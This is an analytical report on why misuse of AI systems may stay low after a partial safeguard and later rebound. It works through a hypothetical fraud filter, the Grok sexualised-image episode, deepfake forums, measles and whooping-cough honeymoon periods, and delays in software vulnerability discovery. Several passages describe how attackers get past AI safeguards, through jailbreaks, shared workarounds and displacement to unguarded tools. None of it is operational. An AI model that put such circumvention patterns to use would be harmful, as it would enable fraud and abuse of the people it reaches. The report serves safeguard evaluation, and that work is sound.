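# Early low incident rates under partial AI safeguards and the risk of a later rebound

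## What a quiet period after a new safeguard could mean

A partial safeguard on an artificial intelligence (AI) system stops some attempts at misuse but not others. Misuse here means deliberate harm by people who use the system, such as fraud, computer intrusion or nonconsensual sexual images. It does not include an AI agent overstepping its instructions. After a developer introduces a partial safeguard, known cases of misuse may become rarer. They may stay rare for years or become more common again, and people usually decide how much to rely on the safeguard before they can tell which will happen.

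Suppose fraudsters use a company's chatbot to write messages that imitate banks. The company counts 100 such frauds a month from victims' reports and its own checks. It adds a filter that blocks requests that look like fraud, and the count drops to 30 a month. But the filter also blocks honest customers, such as bank employees who want sample messages for staff training, and reviewers have to spend time checking what it blocks. Three months later, a manager has to decide whether to relax the precautions, which could mean loosening the filter, using fewer reviewers, or putting a more capable model behind the same filter.

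Perhaps the filter works and will keep working. Much misuse is casual. In January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. CIR's *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis of 1,625 abusive requests from a single hour, found similar or repeated wording in more than half of them. CIR had searched by keyword, which makes the requests it collected look more uniform than the full set, but a simple filter can discourage people who paste the same line as everybody else. If most of the company's fraudsters resemble them, the count may stay near 30. Even then the manager has no reason to relax, because the filter is preventing the other 70 frauds.

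The quiet may also mean that the fraudsters have not adapted yet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, attackers keep finding new ways past the most advanced models, and developers repair the models afterwards because they need examples of a failure before they can train against it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, add that a safeguard's effectiveness can change after release as the pool of adversaries grows. The more people try, the more likely it is that one of them gets through, and a working trick is easy to share. Frauds could therefore jump from 30 one month to 100 the next, and nobody could have predicted the jump from the first three months' figures.

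The fraudsters may also still be active but unnoticed. Some may have switched to another company's chatbot or to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run privately. Others may have stayed and become harder to notice. Suppose there were 200 frauds a month before the filter and the company noticed half of them. The filter stops 40 per cent, which leaves 120. If the company now notices only a quarter of those, it counts 30. Recorded frauds have then fallen from 100 to 30, or by 70 per cent, while actual frauds on its chatbot have fallen by only 40 per cent. If the fraudsters whom the filter stopped now use another company's chatbot, victims are no better off.

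When the numbers are smaller, the fall may be due to chance. A drop from ten frauds to three is also a fall of 70 per cent, but if frauds arrive independently and at an unchanged rate, 13 of them will split at least that unevenly between two equal periods about one time in eleven. A developer is also most likely to add a filter after an unusually bad month, when incidents would have fallen back anyway. The numbers are even smaller for the gravest harms. Clymer and colleagues count a misuse attempt only when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A developer might see no successful attempts of that kind in the quarter before a safeguard or the quarter after, whatever the safeguard's quality.

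### Terms

Several of these explanations may be true of the same 70 per cent. The following terms distinguish them, with examples that continue to use the fraud filter.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | An effort by a person to cause harm, whether or not it succeeds | A fraudster asks the chatbot for a message that imitates a bank |
| Incident | An attempt that succeeds | The chatbot writes the message and a victim pays |
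| Recorded incident | An incident that somebody also detected and counted | The victim's bank traces the message to the chatbot, and the company logs the case |
| Coverage | The share of attempts that meet the safeguard at all | The filter runs on the website but not in the phone app, and 80 of 100 attempts come through the website: 80 per cent |
| Block rate | Among the attempts that meet the safeguard, the share that it stops | The filter stops 60 of those 80: 75 per cent |
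| Adaptation | Attackers learn to get through a safeguard or around it | After four months fraudsters get their messages past the filter again |
| Displacement | Adaptation in which attackers move to a target, tool or method that the safeguard does not cover | Fraudsters switch to the phone app or to a rival's chatbot |
| Decay | A safeguard loses effect without any new attacker technique, through waning, neglect or withdrawal | The company moves its reviewers to other work, and nobody acts on the filter's warnings |
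| Honeymoon period | An early stretch in which incidents are rarer than they will be once the same safeguard has been in place for long | 30 frauds a month in the first quarter, 60 a month two years later |
| Rebound | A rise in incidents after the early low | The climb from 30 to 60 |

The term "honeymoon period" comes from epidemiology. Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues (2013) use it in *Towards the endgame and beyond* for the low incidence that follows a mass vaccination campaign while people without immunity accumulate.

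Coverage and block rate combine by multiplication:

incidents = attempts × (1 − coverage × block rate)

With the figures in the table, 100 attempts leave 100 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 40 incidents. Very different safeguards can produce the same result. A filter that meets every attempt and stops 70 per cent of them cuts incidents by 70 per cent, and so does a perfect filter that meets only 70 per cent of attempts. A manager who knows only the total number of incidents cannot tell which filter the company has. Fraudsters can learn what the first filter misses. The second stops everything it meets, but it is vulnerable to displacement because everyone it stops can look for a route it does not cover.

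Rebounds differ in size. If the company had 100 incidents a month before the filter and 30 just after, a later level of 60 is a partial return, and the filter still prevents many frauds. A level of 100 is a complete return, and 130 exceeds the level before the safeguard. None of these figures means much without the number of attempts. If the chatbot becomes popular and attempts treble, a filter that still stops 70 per cent of them lets through 90 incidents instead of 30. That looks like a nearly complete return, even though the filter is as effective as it was at the start. The proper comparison is with the number of incidents that would have occurred at the same date without the safeguard, which can only be estimated.

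### The main kinds of AI safeguard

The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests AI models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case uses a somewhat wider set of safeguards.

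- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests.
- Classifiers are separate models that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful.
- Account bans shut out users who go on making suspicious requests after a suspension and a warning.
- Identity checks, which resemble the "know your customer" rules for banks, make it harder for a banned user to come back under another name.

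*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes restricted access, in which a developer vets people before letting them use a model that could do serious damage.

These measures affect different parts of the formula. Refusal training and classifiers act on each request and set the block rate. People usually defeat them with a jailbreak, which gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so finding one can lower the block rate across that whole range. Restricted access reduces the number of people who can make an attempt. Bans and identity checks also do this to some extent, and they slow adaptation because a person who keeps losing accounts has less time for trial and error. Repairs help the defender. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains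 its models on new ones every 24 hours. If a real developer did the same, its safeguard would be somewhat different after three months, and a count that stayed low could be due as much to the repairs as to the original design.

### The public record so far

Incident counts from earlier safeguards could help interpret a quiet period, but a search of research papers, incident databases and news reports found no long public series of AI misuse incidents that starts before a safeguard and continues well after it. Developers' own figures on account bans and child-safety reports, which the search did not cover, may contain one. Some counts do span several years, such as TIME's figure of an eightfold rise since 2022 in reports of malicious actors using AI. But that rise is not tied to any particular safeguard, and such counts depend on who reports incidents. The AI Incident Database, for instance,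 relies on submissions from the public and from experts, as MIT cautions in its analysis of the data.

The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement is from Grok and covers about three weeks. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok's public account on X posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk shared pictures made by the chatbot on 31 December 2025, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date. They conservatively estimate that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. Around 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. A week later, X announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found people in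 minimal attire in 53 per cent of the account's images sampled from 25 December to 1 January, and in less than 10 per cent of those sampled from 13 and 14 January.

On X, the fall was steeper than the imaginary company's 70 per cent. But the restrictions did not cover Grok's own website and app, where people could make far more explicit pictures in private. The day after the paywall went up, CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to identify two workarounds that users had already found. Reuters reporters tested the chatbot again some weeks later. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried their findings, reported that the flood of images on the public account had stopped but that the chatbot still made them on request. Anyone who counted only public posts would have concluded that the restrictions had worked. It is unknown how many people moved from the public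 account to the private tools, so the total may have fallen a lot or only a little. AI Forensics measured shares of samples, not totals. The craze, which had grown through December and taken off when Musk joined in, might also have faded without the restrictions.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides a longer series on the trade in such images, though it covers a law and a site closure rather than a developer's change to a model. It tracked three forums weekly for 48 weeks. In the middle of that period, on 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, shut down. The paper used the traffic in other kinds of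 pornography on the same forums to estimate what would have happened without these events. Deepfake activity stayed at or above that estimate on all three forums. On two it rose only after the events, and on the third it had begun to rise earlier.

A count at MrDeepfakes alone would have dropped to zero after the closure. The figures from the three forums rule out a lasting decline on those sites and are consistent with displacement. They do not prove displacement, because image generators could have become better or easier to use in the same months, which would have increased deepfakes relative to other pornography even without the closure. The early rise on one forum suggests this second explanation.

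Three weeks of Grok and 48 weeks of forum posts are too little to show what becomes of a safeguard on an AI model over years. An answer has to rest on models, on tests and on cases from elsewhere in which somebody kept counting. Four fields offer such counts, and each isolates something different:

- Childhood vaccination has an opponent that cannot plan, so a rebound there shows how much can go wrong without anybody's ingenuity.
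- New software shows how long attackers take to learn an unfamiliar product.
- Police takedowns of services that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline with floods of traffic, leave the customers free to look for another seller.
- Engine immobilisers and chip payment cards are technical barriers that spread slowly through a country's cars and cards, so their coverage changes year by year while thieves look for what remains unprotected.

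The AI evidence is more recent and of a different kind. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, are a recent example of a deployed safeguard. The coexistence of guarded and unguarded models is relevant to displacement. Researchers can also simulate a safeguard failure to track the risk after the block rate collapses, which no developer would do with real users.

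## Childhood vaccination and the return of measles and whooping cough

Measles has returned in places where vaccination had made it rare, even though a virus cannot plan. In *Measles in developing countries. Part II. The predicted impact of mass vaccination*, McLean and Anderson (1988) showed how this can happen by simulating a community of 200,000 people. Cases fell very low after vaccination began, stayed low for a long time and then came back, although nobody's immunity had worn off and the virus had not changed. They called the years with few cases the honeymoon period, a phrase McLean (1987) had used as a section heading in a doctoral thesis.

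### Why cases fall too far

A simpler model than theirs is enough to show the mechanism. It divides a population of N people into those who can still catch the disease (S, for susceptible), those who have it and can pass it on (I, infected) and those who are immune (R, recovered). Hollingsworth, Okamoto and Lloyd (2020), in *After the honeymoon, the divorce*, use such a model with births and deaths. If vaccination at birth is added, the yearly changes are:

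change in S = μ(1 − p)N − βSI/N − μS

change in I = βSI/N − (γ + μ)I

Each year there are μN births and μN deaths, so the population stays the same size. Vaccination makes a share p of newborns immune, and the rest join S. The term βSI/N is the number of new infections a year, because each of the I infectious people has β contacts a year that could pass on the disease, and a share S/N of those contacts is with susceptible people. People leave I when they recover, at rate γ, or die, at rate μ.

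An infection therefore lasts 1/(γ + μ) years on average. If everybody else were susceptible, one infectious person would infect β/(γ + μ) others, which is the basic reproduction number, R0. When only a fraction S/N of people are susceptible, the average case infects R0 × S/N others.

In the long run, infection settles where each case leads to exactly one more. That requires R0 × S/N = 1, so the susceptible share must be 1/R0. This does not depend on the vaccinated share p, so a programme that immunises half of all newborns ends up with as many susceptible people as no programme. But with the programme, fewer people become susceptible each year, so fewer have to catch the disease to keep the number of susceptible people constant.

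The number of infections follows from the same balance. Newborns join S at a rate of μ(1 − p)N, and μN/R0 susceptible people die each year of other causes. Infection must account for the remainder:

infections per year = μN(1 − p − 1/R0)

Dividing this by the same expression with p = 0 gives the new long-run level of infection as a share of the old one:

(R0(1 − p) − 1) / (R0 − 1)

This example uses R0 = 15 and p = 0.8, meaning that the vaccine protects 80 per cent of children. An R0 of 15 is plausible for measles, since Corey and Noymer (2016) infer a range of 6.7 to 20 in *A 'post-honeymoon' measles epidemic in Burundi*. Before vaccination, 933 of every 1,000 newborns eventually catch the disease and 67 die of something else first. With vaccination, 800 are immune, 67 still die without catching it, and 133 fall ill. Infection settles at 133/933, or one seventh, of its old level. This fall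 of 86 per cent is slightly more than the 80 per cent of children protected, because each prevented case also prevents some that would have followed from it. To end transmission, p would have to exceed the threshold given by Klepac and colleagues, 1 − 1/R0, which is 93 per cent here.

Infection falls below one seventh of its old level and then rebounds before settling there. When vaccination starts, each case still leads to one more, but only a fifth as many newborns join the susceptible group, while infection keeps removing people from it at nearly the old rate. The group shrinks, each case leads to fewer than one new case, and infections dwindle. Soon so few people are infected that each year's unvaccinated babies make the susceptible group grow again. Cases begin to rise only when the group's share of the population is back at 1/15. They rise from such a low base that the share climbs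 well past 1/15 before the epidemic is large enough to bring it down. The first epidemic can therefore exceed the usual level before vaccination. Smaller ones follow until infection settles.

Many programmes start with a mass campaign, which makes the initial fall larger. Suppose a campaign immunises half of all susceptible people at once, and clinics then immunise a fixed share of newborns. The figures in the table are based on a life expectancy of 60 years, taken from Hollingsworth and colleagues, and on the assumption that nobody catches the disease during the wait.

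| Newborns immunised | Years until the susceptible share is back at 1/15 | Long-run infection, compared with before vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100% |
| 50% | 4 | 46% |
| 80% | 13 | 14% |
| 90% | 42 | 4% |

Low early case counts are most misleading when the vaccination programme is weak. If half of newborns are immunised, cases stay near zero for about four years but eventually settle at almost half their old level. The eventual level is close to the early one if 90 per cent are immunised. Case counts after three years would not be enough to tell the two programmes apart.

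McLean and Anderson's simulations, which also included people's ages and population growth, likewise had longer quiet periods at higher vaccine coverage. McLean and Anderson warned health planners that a major epidemic might follow an apparently successful start, and would not necessarily mean that fewer children were being vaccinated. Introducing the vaccine gradually would make the first fall in cases smaller and less misleading.

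### Measles in Muyinga, Burundi

An epidemic of this kind was under way in rural Burundi in the year their paper came out. Vaccination in Muyinga, a health district of about 330,000 people, had begun with a mass campaign in 1981. According to *A Measles Outbreak in a Highly Vaccinated Population* (Chen and Moriniere, 1993), a training exercise based on the district's real records, measles fell from 16.6 cases per 1,000 people in 1980 to 3.4 in 1987, and deaths from it fell by a similar proportion. By 1988, clinics had vaccinated 68 per cent of children by the age of two. That year Muyinga had its first major measles epidemic since 1980, and people asked whether the money spent on vaccination had been wasted.

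The fall before the epidemic was probably real. A collapse in reporting is unlikely to explain it, because the same surveillance system kept recording steady rates of chickenpox, which had no programme against it. Corey and Noymer later tested the monthly figures for 1981 to 1992 and found no significant tendency for the two diseases to rise and fall together. The size of the fall is less certain, because 1980 was itself an epidemic year and no earlier figures exist. Some of the drop may be the ordinary trough between epidemics.

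The vaccine also protected fewer than 68 per cent of children, because it did not work for everyone who received it. In *A 'post-honeymoon period' measles outbreak in Muyinga sector, Burundi*, Chen, Weierbach, Bisoffi and colleagues (1994) used a census of the affected area to estimate that a dose given at nine months prevented measles in 73 per cent of children. Multiplying the 68 per cent coverage by this estimate, as one would multiply a filter's coverage by its block rate, gives about 50 per cent of children protected. In the simple model, that is far below the level needed to stop transmission.

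Corey and Noymer simulated the district with Burundi's birth and death rates and a vaccination campaign like the one in 1981. Their model produced several quiet years and then an epidemic larger than any before it. The ages of the simulated patients roughly matched the real ones, with 55 per cent between six months and two years old, compared with 51 per cent in Muyinga. In the model, immunising less than 80 per cent of children led to an epidemic within 15 years, and lasting suppression required immunising more than 90 per cent. The model leaves out infections brought in from neighbouring districts, although Muyinga was too small to sustain measles without them. The timing of the real epidemic may therefore have depended partly on when the virus arrived.

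There was some warning. Chen and Moriniere note that cases in Muyinga had been increasing since 1984, mostly among children too young or too old for the programme. The total was still low, but these children made up a growing share of it.

Reported measles across Burundi fell from 12.1 cases per 1,000 people in 1980 to 6.2 in 1988, even with the epidemic included, so the rebound did not mean that the programme had failed. The rebound was partial, but it would have been a mistake to treat the best years as the permanent result. American epidemiologists came close to that mistake in the 1960s. According to *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*, they thought that the United States could eliminate measles by 1967 if vaccination and surveillance improved. Cases had fallen by more than 90 per cent by then, but elimination took another 26 years and required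 a routine second dose.

### Whooping cough and better tests

Whooping cough, or pertussis, is harder to interpret because its vaccines wear off and laboratories have become better at detecting it. Vaccination from the 1940s onwards cut recorded cases by more than 90 per cent in many countries, but in recent decades the disease has returned in several where nearly all children get the vaccine. *Maternal pertussis immunization and the blunting of routine vaccine effectiveness* (Briga, Goult and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work that explains the American resurgence as the end of a honeymoon. At first, vaccinated children live among adults who became immune by having the disease. As those adults die, people protected only by an imperfect vaccine replace them. The model reproduces both the resurgence and its shift towards teenagers and adults, and infection settles below its old level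 after several decades, but other causes could produce a similar curve.

Sweden stopped vaccinating children against whooping cough for 17 years because of safety concerns, then started again in 1997 with a different vaccine that more than 97 per cent of children received. Cases among young children fell quickly. Recorded cases increased again from 2014, mainly among people over ten, and the average age of confirmed patients rose from about 6 in 1997 to 30 in 2019. But laboratories had also been switching from growing the bacterium to PCR, a genetic test, and cases confirmed by PCR jumped in 2014. Some researchers think better testing explains the whole resurgence. Others blame fading immunity or a bacterium that no longer matches the vaccine well.

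*Quantifying the impact of vaccination on pertussis dynamics in Sweden* (Brett, Tredennick and colleagues, 2026) fits a model that allows for fading immunity, incomplete protection and changes in reporting. In the best fit, the vaccine at first prevents 59 per cent of the infections that exposure would otherwise cause, and protection lasts 44 years on average. The chance that an infection is recorded more than doubles after 2014. The researchers conclude that the rise was partly a real rebound and partly better detection. That seems more likely than either explanation alone, though the model fits the data only loosely, and its simulations match the recent rise among people over ten only when a chance upsurge coincides with the change in reporting.

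The same model suggests that the earlier decline in infections was smaller than it appeared, because infections in vaccinated people were about 30 times less likely to be recorded than infections in unvaccinated people. A safeguard can thus make incidents rarer and also make the remaining ones harder to detect, as with the fraud filter, where the company notices a smaller share of the fraud that gets through. Under the model, elimination is also impossible with this vaccine, since Brett and colleagues' estimates imply that it would require vaccinating about 210 per cent of children.

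Studies with a comparison group can still miss a delayed effect. Many countries now vaccinate pregnant women to protect newborns from whooping cough, but the mother's antibodies may weaken the baby's response to its own later doses. Briga and colleagues found four field studies of this, none with more than six years of follow-up. On average, fully vaccinated babies of vaccinated mothers had 0.71 times the risk of other babies, with a margin of error from 0.38 to 1.32. In their simulations, even when the mothers' vaccination did weaken the babies' response, this ratio stayed below one for more than a decade before rising above it. The field studies may therefore have been too early to detect the weakening.

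### How long protection has to last

Fading immunity is a form of decay that also returns people to the susceptible stock. MenAfriVac, a vaccine against group A meningococcal meningitis, shows how much can depend on how quickly immunity fades. Since 2010, health services in sub-Saharan Africa have given it to more than 300 million people, and confirmed group A cases have fallen by more than 99 per cent in fully vaccinated populations. This fall does not measure how long the vaccine protects people.

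Karachaliou Prasinou, Conlan and Trotter (2021), in *Understanding the Role of Duration of Vaccine Protection with MenAfriVac*, simulated meningitis A in Chad from 2010 to 2060, with 200 runs for each vaccination strategy. They defined a resurgence as more than one case per 100,000 people after the first campaigns. If protection lasted 12 years or less on average, a resurgence always followed. At 16 years, 69.5 per cent of runs ended in elimination, and at 18 years or more, all of them did.

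The quiet period lasted longer than the vaccine's protection. When protection averaged five years, cases began to rise ten years after the vaccine's introduction, and when it averaged ten years, they began to rise after about 17. In year nine, a vaccine that protected people for five years and one that protected them for twenty would both have looked like complete successes. Antibody studies can help to distinguish the two vaccines, but the two studies that Karachaliou Prasinou and colleagues used disagreed about how long protection lasts. The team's thresholds are also specific to a model in which the transmission rate and the length of natural immunity are uncertain.

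Even a vaccine that allowed a resurgence would be worth having. If protection lasted ten years, the current programme would prevent two thirds of cases up to 2060, and adding a booster dose would raise that to 79 per cent.

### Stopping a control that gives no immunity

Some controls keep people from catching a disease without making them immune. Examples are insecticide against mosquito-borne infections and social distancing against infections that spread from person to person. The people these measures protect stay susceptible, so the number of susceptible people grows for as long as the measures work.

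Hollingsworth and colleagues simulated what happens when a temporary disease control ends. In one example, a disease with an R0 of 5 is circulating among a million people, and a control halves transmission for a year. Cases fall to almost nothing and stay there for six months after the control stops. A large outbreak then follows. At the worst point, the total number of cases since the control began is about 40 per cent higher than it would have been without the control, a result the researchers call the divorce effect.

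The outbreak causes more infections than the control had postponed, because an epidemic does not stop once it has used up the surplus of susceptible people. Cases are at their peak at that point, and infected people go on infecting others as case numbers fall, so the number of susceptible people drops below its usual level. Some of the people infected would otherwise have caught the disease years later or not at all. The excess is temporary. In the example, the total number of infections stays above what it would have been without the control for about two years, then moves above and below that figure, and the ratio between the two approaches one.

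The effect occurs only if the disease is already established, so that immunity from past infection is holding it in check. Recovery must confer immunity that the control does not, and births or fading immunity must replenish the supply of susceptible people. The control must also end, either because somebody stops it or because mosquitoes become resistant to the insecticide. With perfect controls that lasted less than 20 years and an R0 below 20, the effect always appeared, and the excess peaked at 20 to 60 per cent. Controls that continued for long enough avoided it, but this could take decades. Vaccines did not produce it, even when their protection was fairly short-lived.

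Timing the control carefully helped only a little. Hollingsworth and colleagues split a year of control into twelve separate months, each timed to keep the later excess small. For a disease that spreads directly between people, this removed nearly all of the divorce effect but also most of the benefit of control.

These results all come from simulations. Hollingsworth and colleagues do not present a confirmed example from the field, and they argue that one would be easy to miss, because researchers tend to count cases over short periods and the incidence of diseases such as dengue varies greatly from year to year. They do not recommend abandoning existing programmes, but they want health authorities to plan how to end them.

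### What could accumulate in AI misuse

Measles returned to Muyinga because more children had become susceptible. A similar rebound in AI misuse would need something that builds up while incidents are rare.

The nearest equivalent to people without immunity is people and organisations that have not learned to protect themselves. Suppose some bank customers become suspicious of fake messages only after losing money to one. When a chatbot's filter cuts such frauds from 100 a month to 30, fewer customers learn to be suspicious, and new customers keep arriving. The filter resembles insecticide more than a vaccine, since it protects people without making them any harder to deceive. If the company later removed it, fraudsters could find more easy victims than if the filter had never existed. That would be a divorce effect, but it would occur only if customers had learned mainly from experience.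 Banks can also warn customers who have never lost anything, and a period with few frauds gives them time to do so.

Would-be attackers may accumulate too. Blocking a fraudster's request does not remove him from the pool of potential attackers the way vaccination removes a child from the susceptible population, because he can try again tomorrow. If ten blocked fraudsters a month start waiting for another opportunity, and each gives up after a year on average, the number waiting levels off at about 120. A new jailbreak could let all of them through in the same week. If they instead lose interest after a few days, or find another chatbot at once, few will be waiting when a jailbreak appears. The company might be able to tell which is happening from its log of blocked requests, but not from victims' reports of fraud.

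More capable models fit the comparison with susceptible people less well. They can make misuse easier or more harmful over time, but they would do so without the safeguard too, and incidents do not use them up. An epidemic ends when it runs short of susceptible people. Misuse that rises because models have improved has no such limit, so it is more like an increase in R0 than an increase in the number of susceptible people.

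The comparison with AI misuse is weakest on contagion. Each measles case comes from an earlier one, so cases can stay low for years before an epidemic. If fraudsters act independently, a filter that stops 70 per cent of attempts reduces frauds by 70 per cent, with no honeymoon period. Misuse can spread by imitation, as the surge in Grok images after Musk's posts suggests, but there is no reason to expect it to settle at anything like 1/R0. A developer can also disable a shared jailbreak for everybody at once, whereas a vaccine has to reach children one by one.

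The timescales also differ. Muyinga's susceptible children accumulated over seven years because the number grew only as children were born. A chatbot can gain users much faster than a district gains children, and attackers can look for a way past its filter from the first day. Incidents could therefore rebound because attackers adapted, long before any comparable susceptible group had built up.

Epidemiologists can test blood samples for antibodies to see whether the number of susceptible people is growing while cases are still rare. Hollingsworth and colleagues recommend tracking susceptibility alongside cases for this reason. A bank could similarly send harmless imitation frauds to a sample of consenting customers every few months. If more of them fell for the messages each time, the bank would know that its customers were becoming easier to deceive, even while the number of real frauds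 stayed at 30.

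## The delay before attackers find flaws in new software

Unlike a virus, an attacker can study a safeguard, but studying takes time. For software, there is a long public record of how much time. Attackers and security researchers both search programs for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let somebody break in, and public databases list those that become public knowledge. A vulnerability makes incidents possible, like a newly discovered way past the fraud filter, but is not itself an incident.

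*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that the time from a program's release to the discovery of its first vulnerability tends to be longer than the time from the first discovery to the second. The paper tested whether vulnerabilities follow the pattern programmers usually expect of flaws, in which people find most of them soon after release, when there are the most left to find, including the obvious ones.

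### The honeymoon ratio

The researchers collected release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular software packages, including Windows, the Firefox browser and the Apache web server. They matched these versions with more than 30,000 vulnerabilities that became public between January 1999 and January 2008, and kept only flaws for which somebody had demonstrated a working attack. For each version they then compared two waits:

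honeymoon ratio = days from release to the first reported vulnerability / days from the first to the second

The ratio is the wait for the first public flaw divided by the further wait for the second. If the first flaw becomes public after 90 days and the second 60 days later, the ratio is 1.5. The ratio was above 1 for 431 of the 700 versions (62 per cent). Its median was 1.54 overall and 1.8 for major releases. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, but waits ranged from one day to more than three years.

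In a simple model where people find flaws independently and at a constant rate, the wait for the first flaw and the wait from the first to the second follow the same distribution, so the ratio of the first wait to the second is above 1 for half of all versions. If the rate is instead k times as high after the first flaw, the chance that the ratio exceeds a number r is k/(k + r), and the median ratio is k. With k = 1.54, 61 per cent of versions would have a ratio above 1, which almost matches the observed share. The results are therefore consistent with discovery speeding up by about half after the first flaw.

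With a median wait of 110 days for the first reported flaw, a version has a 57 per cent chance under the model of getting through its first 90 days without one. At the later, faster rate, the chance would be only modestly lower, at 42 per cent, so three quiet months after a release are weak evidence about the years that follow.

The effect may be smaller than the overall median ratio of 1.54 suggests. Clark and colleagues give a median ratio of 1.23 for open-source software, whose code anybody can read, and 1.48 for closed-source software. The median of a whole set must lie between the medians of its two parts, but 1.54 is above both. The two groups contain 508 and 171 versions, which leaves 21 of the 700 unaccounted for. Those 21 could explain the discrepancy only if nearly all had high ratios and hardly any other version had a ratio between its group's median and 1.54. An error in one of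 the figures seems more likely.

Some versions went on sale with a flaw that was already public. Including these cases lowered the median wait from 110 days to 83 and the median ratio to 1.0, so by that measure the typical version had no honeymoon.

The way companies publish flaws could also produce a high ratio. If a company announces two flaws every 60 days, one day apart, a version released at a random moment will go about 30 days before the first announcement and one more day before the second. Its ratio is about 30, even though nobody learned anything between the two. Such bunching could account for part of the 1.54, but it does not explain everything, since Clark and colleagues also found a weaker speedup between later flaws in some packages.

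### Familiarity and its rivals

Clark and colleagues think the delay arises because attackers have to learn a program before they can break into it. Their best evidence is how quickly attackers find flaws in reused code. Developers rarely write a new version from scratch, and 77 per cent of the first flaws found in new versions were also present in earlier ones. Those flaws cannot have been very easy to find, because they had gone unreported throughout the life of at least one earlier version. Yet the honeymoon ratio was only about half as high when the first flaw was in old code as when it was in new code. Reused code seems to shorten the delay because attackers have already studied it.

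Attackers need time to learn a program even when they can read its source code from the start. Open-source versions went a median of 115 days before their first reported flaw, compared with 98 days for closed-source versions.

The number of users might explain the same pattern. The Register (2006) described earlier research that fitted an S-shaped curve to monthly vulnerability figures. On that account, people find few flaws at first both because they know little about new software and because few computers run it. A program with few users is less rewarding to attack. Old code runs on more machines than new code, so people might find its flaws sooner even if familiarity made no difference. The 2010 study cannot separate the two causes.

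It also doesn't establish why the second flaw is found faster than the first. The first discovery may teach people what kind of mistake to look for, give them reusable tools, or attract other attackers. The researchers left these possibilities for later work.

Whatever the cause, the delay can make a new product look safer than an old one. Microsoft credited a new development process with reducing vulnerabilities in Windows. Windows Vista had 66 in its first year, while its predecessor, Windows XP, had 119 in the same period. But XP was then six years old, so the comparison could not show that the new process worked. Clark and colleagues point out that XP had only 28 vulnerabilities in its own first year. Comparing first years is not quite fair to Vista either, because more people may have been looking for flaws by the time it came out.

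### Evidence that software improves with age

Reliability engineers, by contrast, expect flaws to become rarer and harder to find, because a program contains a limited number of them and people repair the ones they find. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, note that this implies the time between successive security fixes should increase.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, looked for such a trend in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They studied the seven and a half years after the release of version 2.3 in May 1998, and traced 140 vulnerabilities to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 62 per cent were present in version 2.3. That is about what one would expect, since at least 61 per cent of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since 2.3.

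Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Using a reliability model, Ozment and Schechter estimated an expected rate of one flaw every 20 days at the start of the study and one every 42 days at the end. They also estimated that people had found about two thirds of the original flaws by then. Half of the reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to find.

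The decline was also uneven. OpenBSD's developers release a new version about every six months, so adding the counts for successive versions gives approximate yearly totals.

| Year after the release of version 2.3 | Original flaws reported or repaired |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 24 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 10 |
| 8 (first half only) | 1 |

Someone who checked after two years would have seen the count fall from 16 to 11 and might have concluded that the system was getting safer. In the third year the count more than doubled. It did not show a statistically significant decline until the end of the sixth year.

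Even this long decline has more than one possible explanation. Ozment and Schechter note that the number of discoveries depends on how many people are looking, how skilled they are and how much time they spend, none of which appears in vulnerability reports. If people had lost interest in OpenBSD, the count would have fallen even if the code had not improved. Ozment and Schechter also counted some bundles of repairs as a single flaw, which may have exaggerated the trend. But they left out new protections that made the remaining flaws less harmful, so security may have improved in ways the count did not measure.

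Ozment and Schechter were responding to Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), which found no convincing decline in the rate at which people discovered flaws in three of the four operating systems it examined. Rescorla could not rule out that people go on finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. His database did not reliably record when each flaw first entered the software. Ozment and Schechter solved this problem by inspecting old versions of the code. But they deliberately chose OpenBSD, whose developers were unusually careful, so a decline there does not imply one in Windows.

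A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports their result. It extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. In both programs, the number of known vulnerabilities per million lines of code generally fell from one version to the next. Newly written code showed no steady improvement, so the gains seem to come from repairing old code rather than making fewer mistakes.

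Shi and colleagues warn that the newest versions look better than they are, because people have not yet found all their flaws. Half of the OpenBSD flaws went unrepaired for more than 477 days, and half of the Firefox flaws for more than 308. A three-month-old version will therefore nearly always have a good record.

### What happens after the first flaw

The two views imply opposite trends just after the first discovery. The time between discoveries should shrink if attackers are limited by their unfamiliarity with the software, but grow from the start if they are limited by the supply of flaws. Under Rescorla's constant rate, it would stay the same.

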